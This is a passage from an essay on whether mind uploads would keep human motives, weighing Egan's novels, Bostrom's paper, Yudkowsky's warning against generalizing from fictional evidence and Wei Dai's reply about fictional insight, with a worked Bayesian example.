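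So the bias can exaggerate drift, because a plot needs something startling to happen, or hide it, because readers need characters they can identify with, as Anders Sandberg said of *Diaspora*. Correcting for the bias doesn't settle who is right about human motives, because the outcomes too dull to sell many books could favor either side. Uploads might live much as retired people do now, which would fit the inheritance argument, or they might gradually lose interest in everything and sit in an archive, as Szabo feared.

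Bostrom's paper treats the subject very differently from the fiction because it lists possibilities instead of telling a story. He wrote that a successful upload would preserve the original's values, but he also considered what could still go wrong. An upload might rapidly make itself more intelligent and impose its selfish preferences on everyone else, a danger that depends on the upload keeping those preferences. Over a much longer period, evolution might erode the values people care about most. Neither danger requires anyone to choose new desires. Bostrom mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* only as a well-known picture of a society that has stopped progressing.

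Yudkowsky made a broader objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), arguing that removing specific biases isn't enough because a story isn't an analysis. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details. LessWrong's glossary entry *generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

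These details require a lot of evidence. Each *bit* of evidence halves the number of possibilities that remain, so it would take 100 bits to single out one scenario among 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits, four would be left. Yudkowsky complained that people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped those 98 bits and are arguing about the last two. Someone who asks whether uploads will end up like Peer has skipped them too. But the claim that uploads will come to want different things is much less specific than Peer's exoself and his warehouse, so it needs far less evidence before it deserves attention.

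Yudkowsky had caught himself making this mistake with Vinge. In a discussion of whether brain-linked computers would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. He decided that Vinge's choice to write Blumenthal that way could count only as slight evidence of what Vinge believed.

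By that rule, Peer is slight evidence of what Egan believed, and Egan's interviews are better evidence. Yet a year later, in *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky suggested that it was no wonder people didn't sign up to be frozen if even science fiction writers thought making table legs was the best anyone could do. Egan had never said that. Peer is one eccentric stowaway, and the city's other inhabitants have different pursuits.

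The existence of a novel should rarely change anyone's estimate much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that most uploads would lose their human motives, and then learns of a novel in which one does. Writers find the idea interesting whether or not it is true, so such a novel might have a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the prediction is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. In that case, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 5.6 per cent.

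### What a story can do

That calculation assumes the reader already had an estimate. Many people have never asked what an upload would do with the power to edit its desires, and a novel may be the first thing that makes them ask. Wei Dai made this point in reply to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010). He distinguished evidence from *insight*, which often consists of noticing a hypothesis that deserved some probability all along. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need insight because it would already have considered every hypothesis, but people can't do that. Dai said that one piece of fiction from 1992 had given him several insights that greatly influenced his life.

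One commenter thought that in a sane world this work would fall to people who directly analyse what could happen, and that storytellers would do it worse. Another accepted this as an ideal, but pointed out that without fiction most readers would never have met the ideas. A third asked whether physicists' thought experiments count as fiction too. The same question applies to the tale of Gandhi and the murder pill, which is also invented. Unlike a novelist, who adds descriptive detail, a philosopher strips such a tale down until readers can check the one step that matters.

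A story can also do something that requires no probabilities. The claim that uploads *must* keep human motives leaves no room for exceptions, so one coherent exception is enough to refute it. David Hawthorne's first edit in *Permutation City* will serve, provided that each step holds up outside the novel:

1. An upload's desires depend on the strengths of connections in a model of its brain. Defenders of the inheritance argument already say this, because it is their reason for expecting desires to survive the scan.
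2. The model is software, so a program can alter those strengths.
3. The upload has a reason to run the program. Hawthorne is unhappy, and people have taken greater risks to escape unhappiness.
4. Afterwards he doesn't want to go back. The wish to go back would be another desire, and the program can alter that too.

None of these steps depends on the dust theory or any other invented physics. Anyone could have written them down without Egan, so the novel isn't evidence for them, though it may be why a reader thought of them.

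The second step is the weak one. Egan can write that a program searched a few billion possibilities and found the smallest change that worked, but nobody knows whether such a search could succeed. If the parts of a brain depend on each other as closely as Yudkowsky believed in 2009, an edit large enough to remove Hawthorne's attachment to the outside world might leave him insane. A defender could then make the narrower claim that any upload which is still sane will have human motives. A novelist can't refute that claim by describing a sane exception, because it takes neuroscience to settle whether such a mind could exist.

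The same novel also refutes the opposite claim, that uploads must lose their human motives, since Thomas keeps his guilt over a murder. Another of Egan's uploads changes almost everything about itself. Readers can't conclude that uploads would divide evenly between these two outcomes, because a novelist who wants a contrast will write one of each, whatever the true proportion.

Readers' reactions do provide a little real evidence about that proportion. *Learning from Counterfactuals* (2020), an online essay, argues that people can learn about themselves from how they respond to events that never happened. Yudkowsky was horrified by the table legs, so he would presumably refuse Peer's edits if he were offered them. Some of his commenters saw nothing wrong with such a life. Yudkowsky and these commenters all had ordinary human brains, but they would apparently have used the same control panel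 in very different ways.
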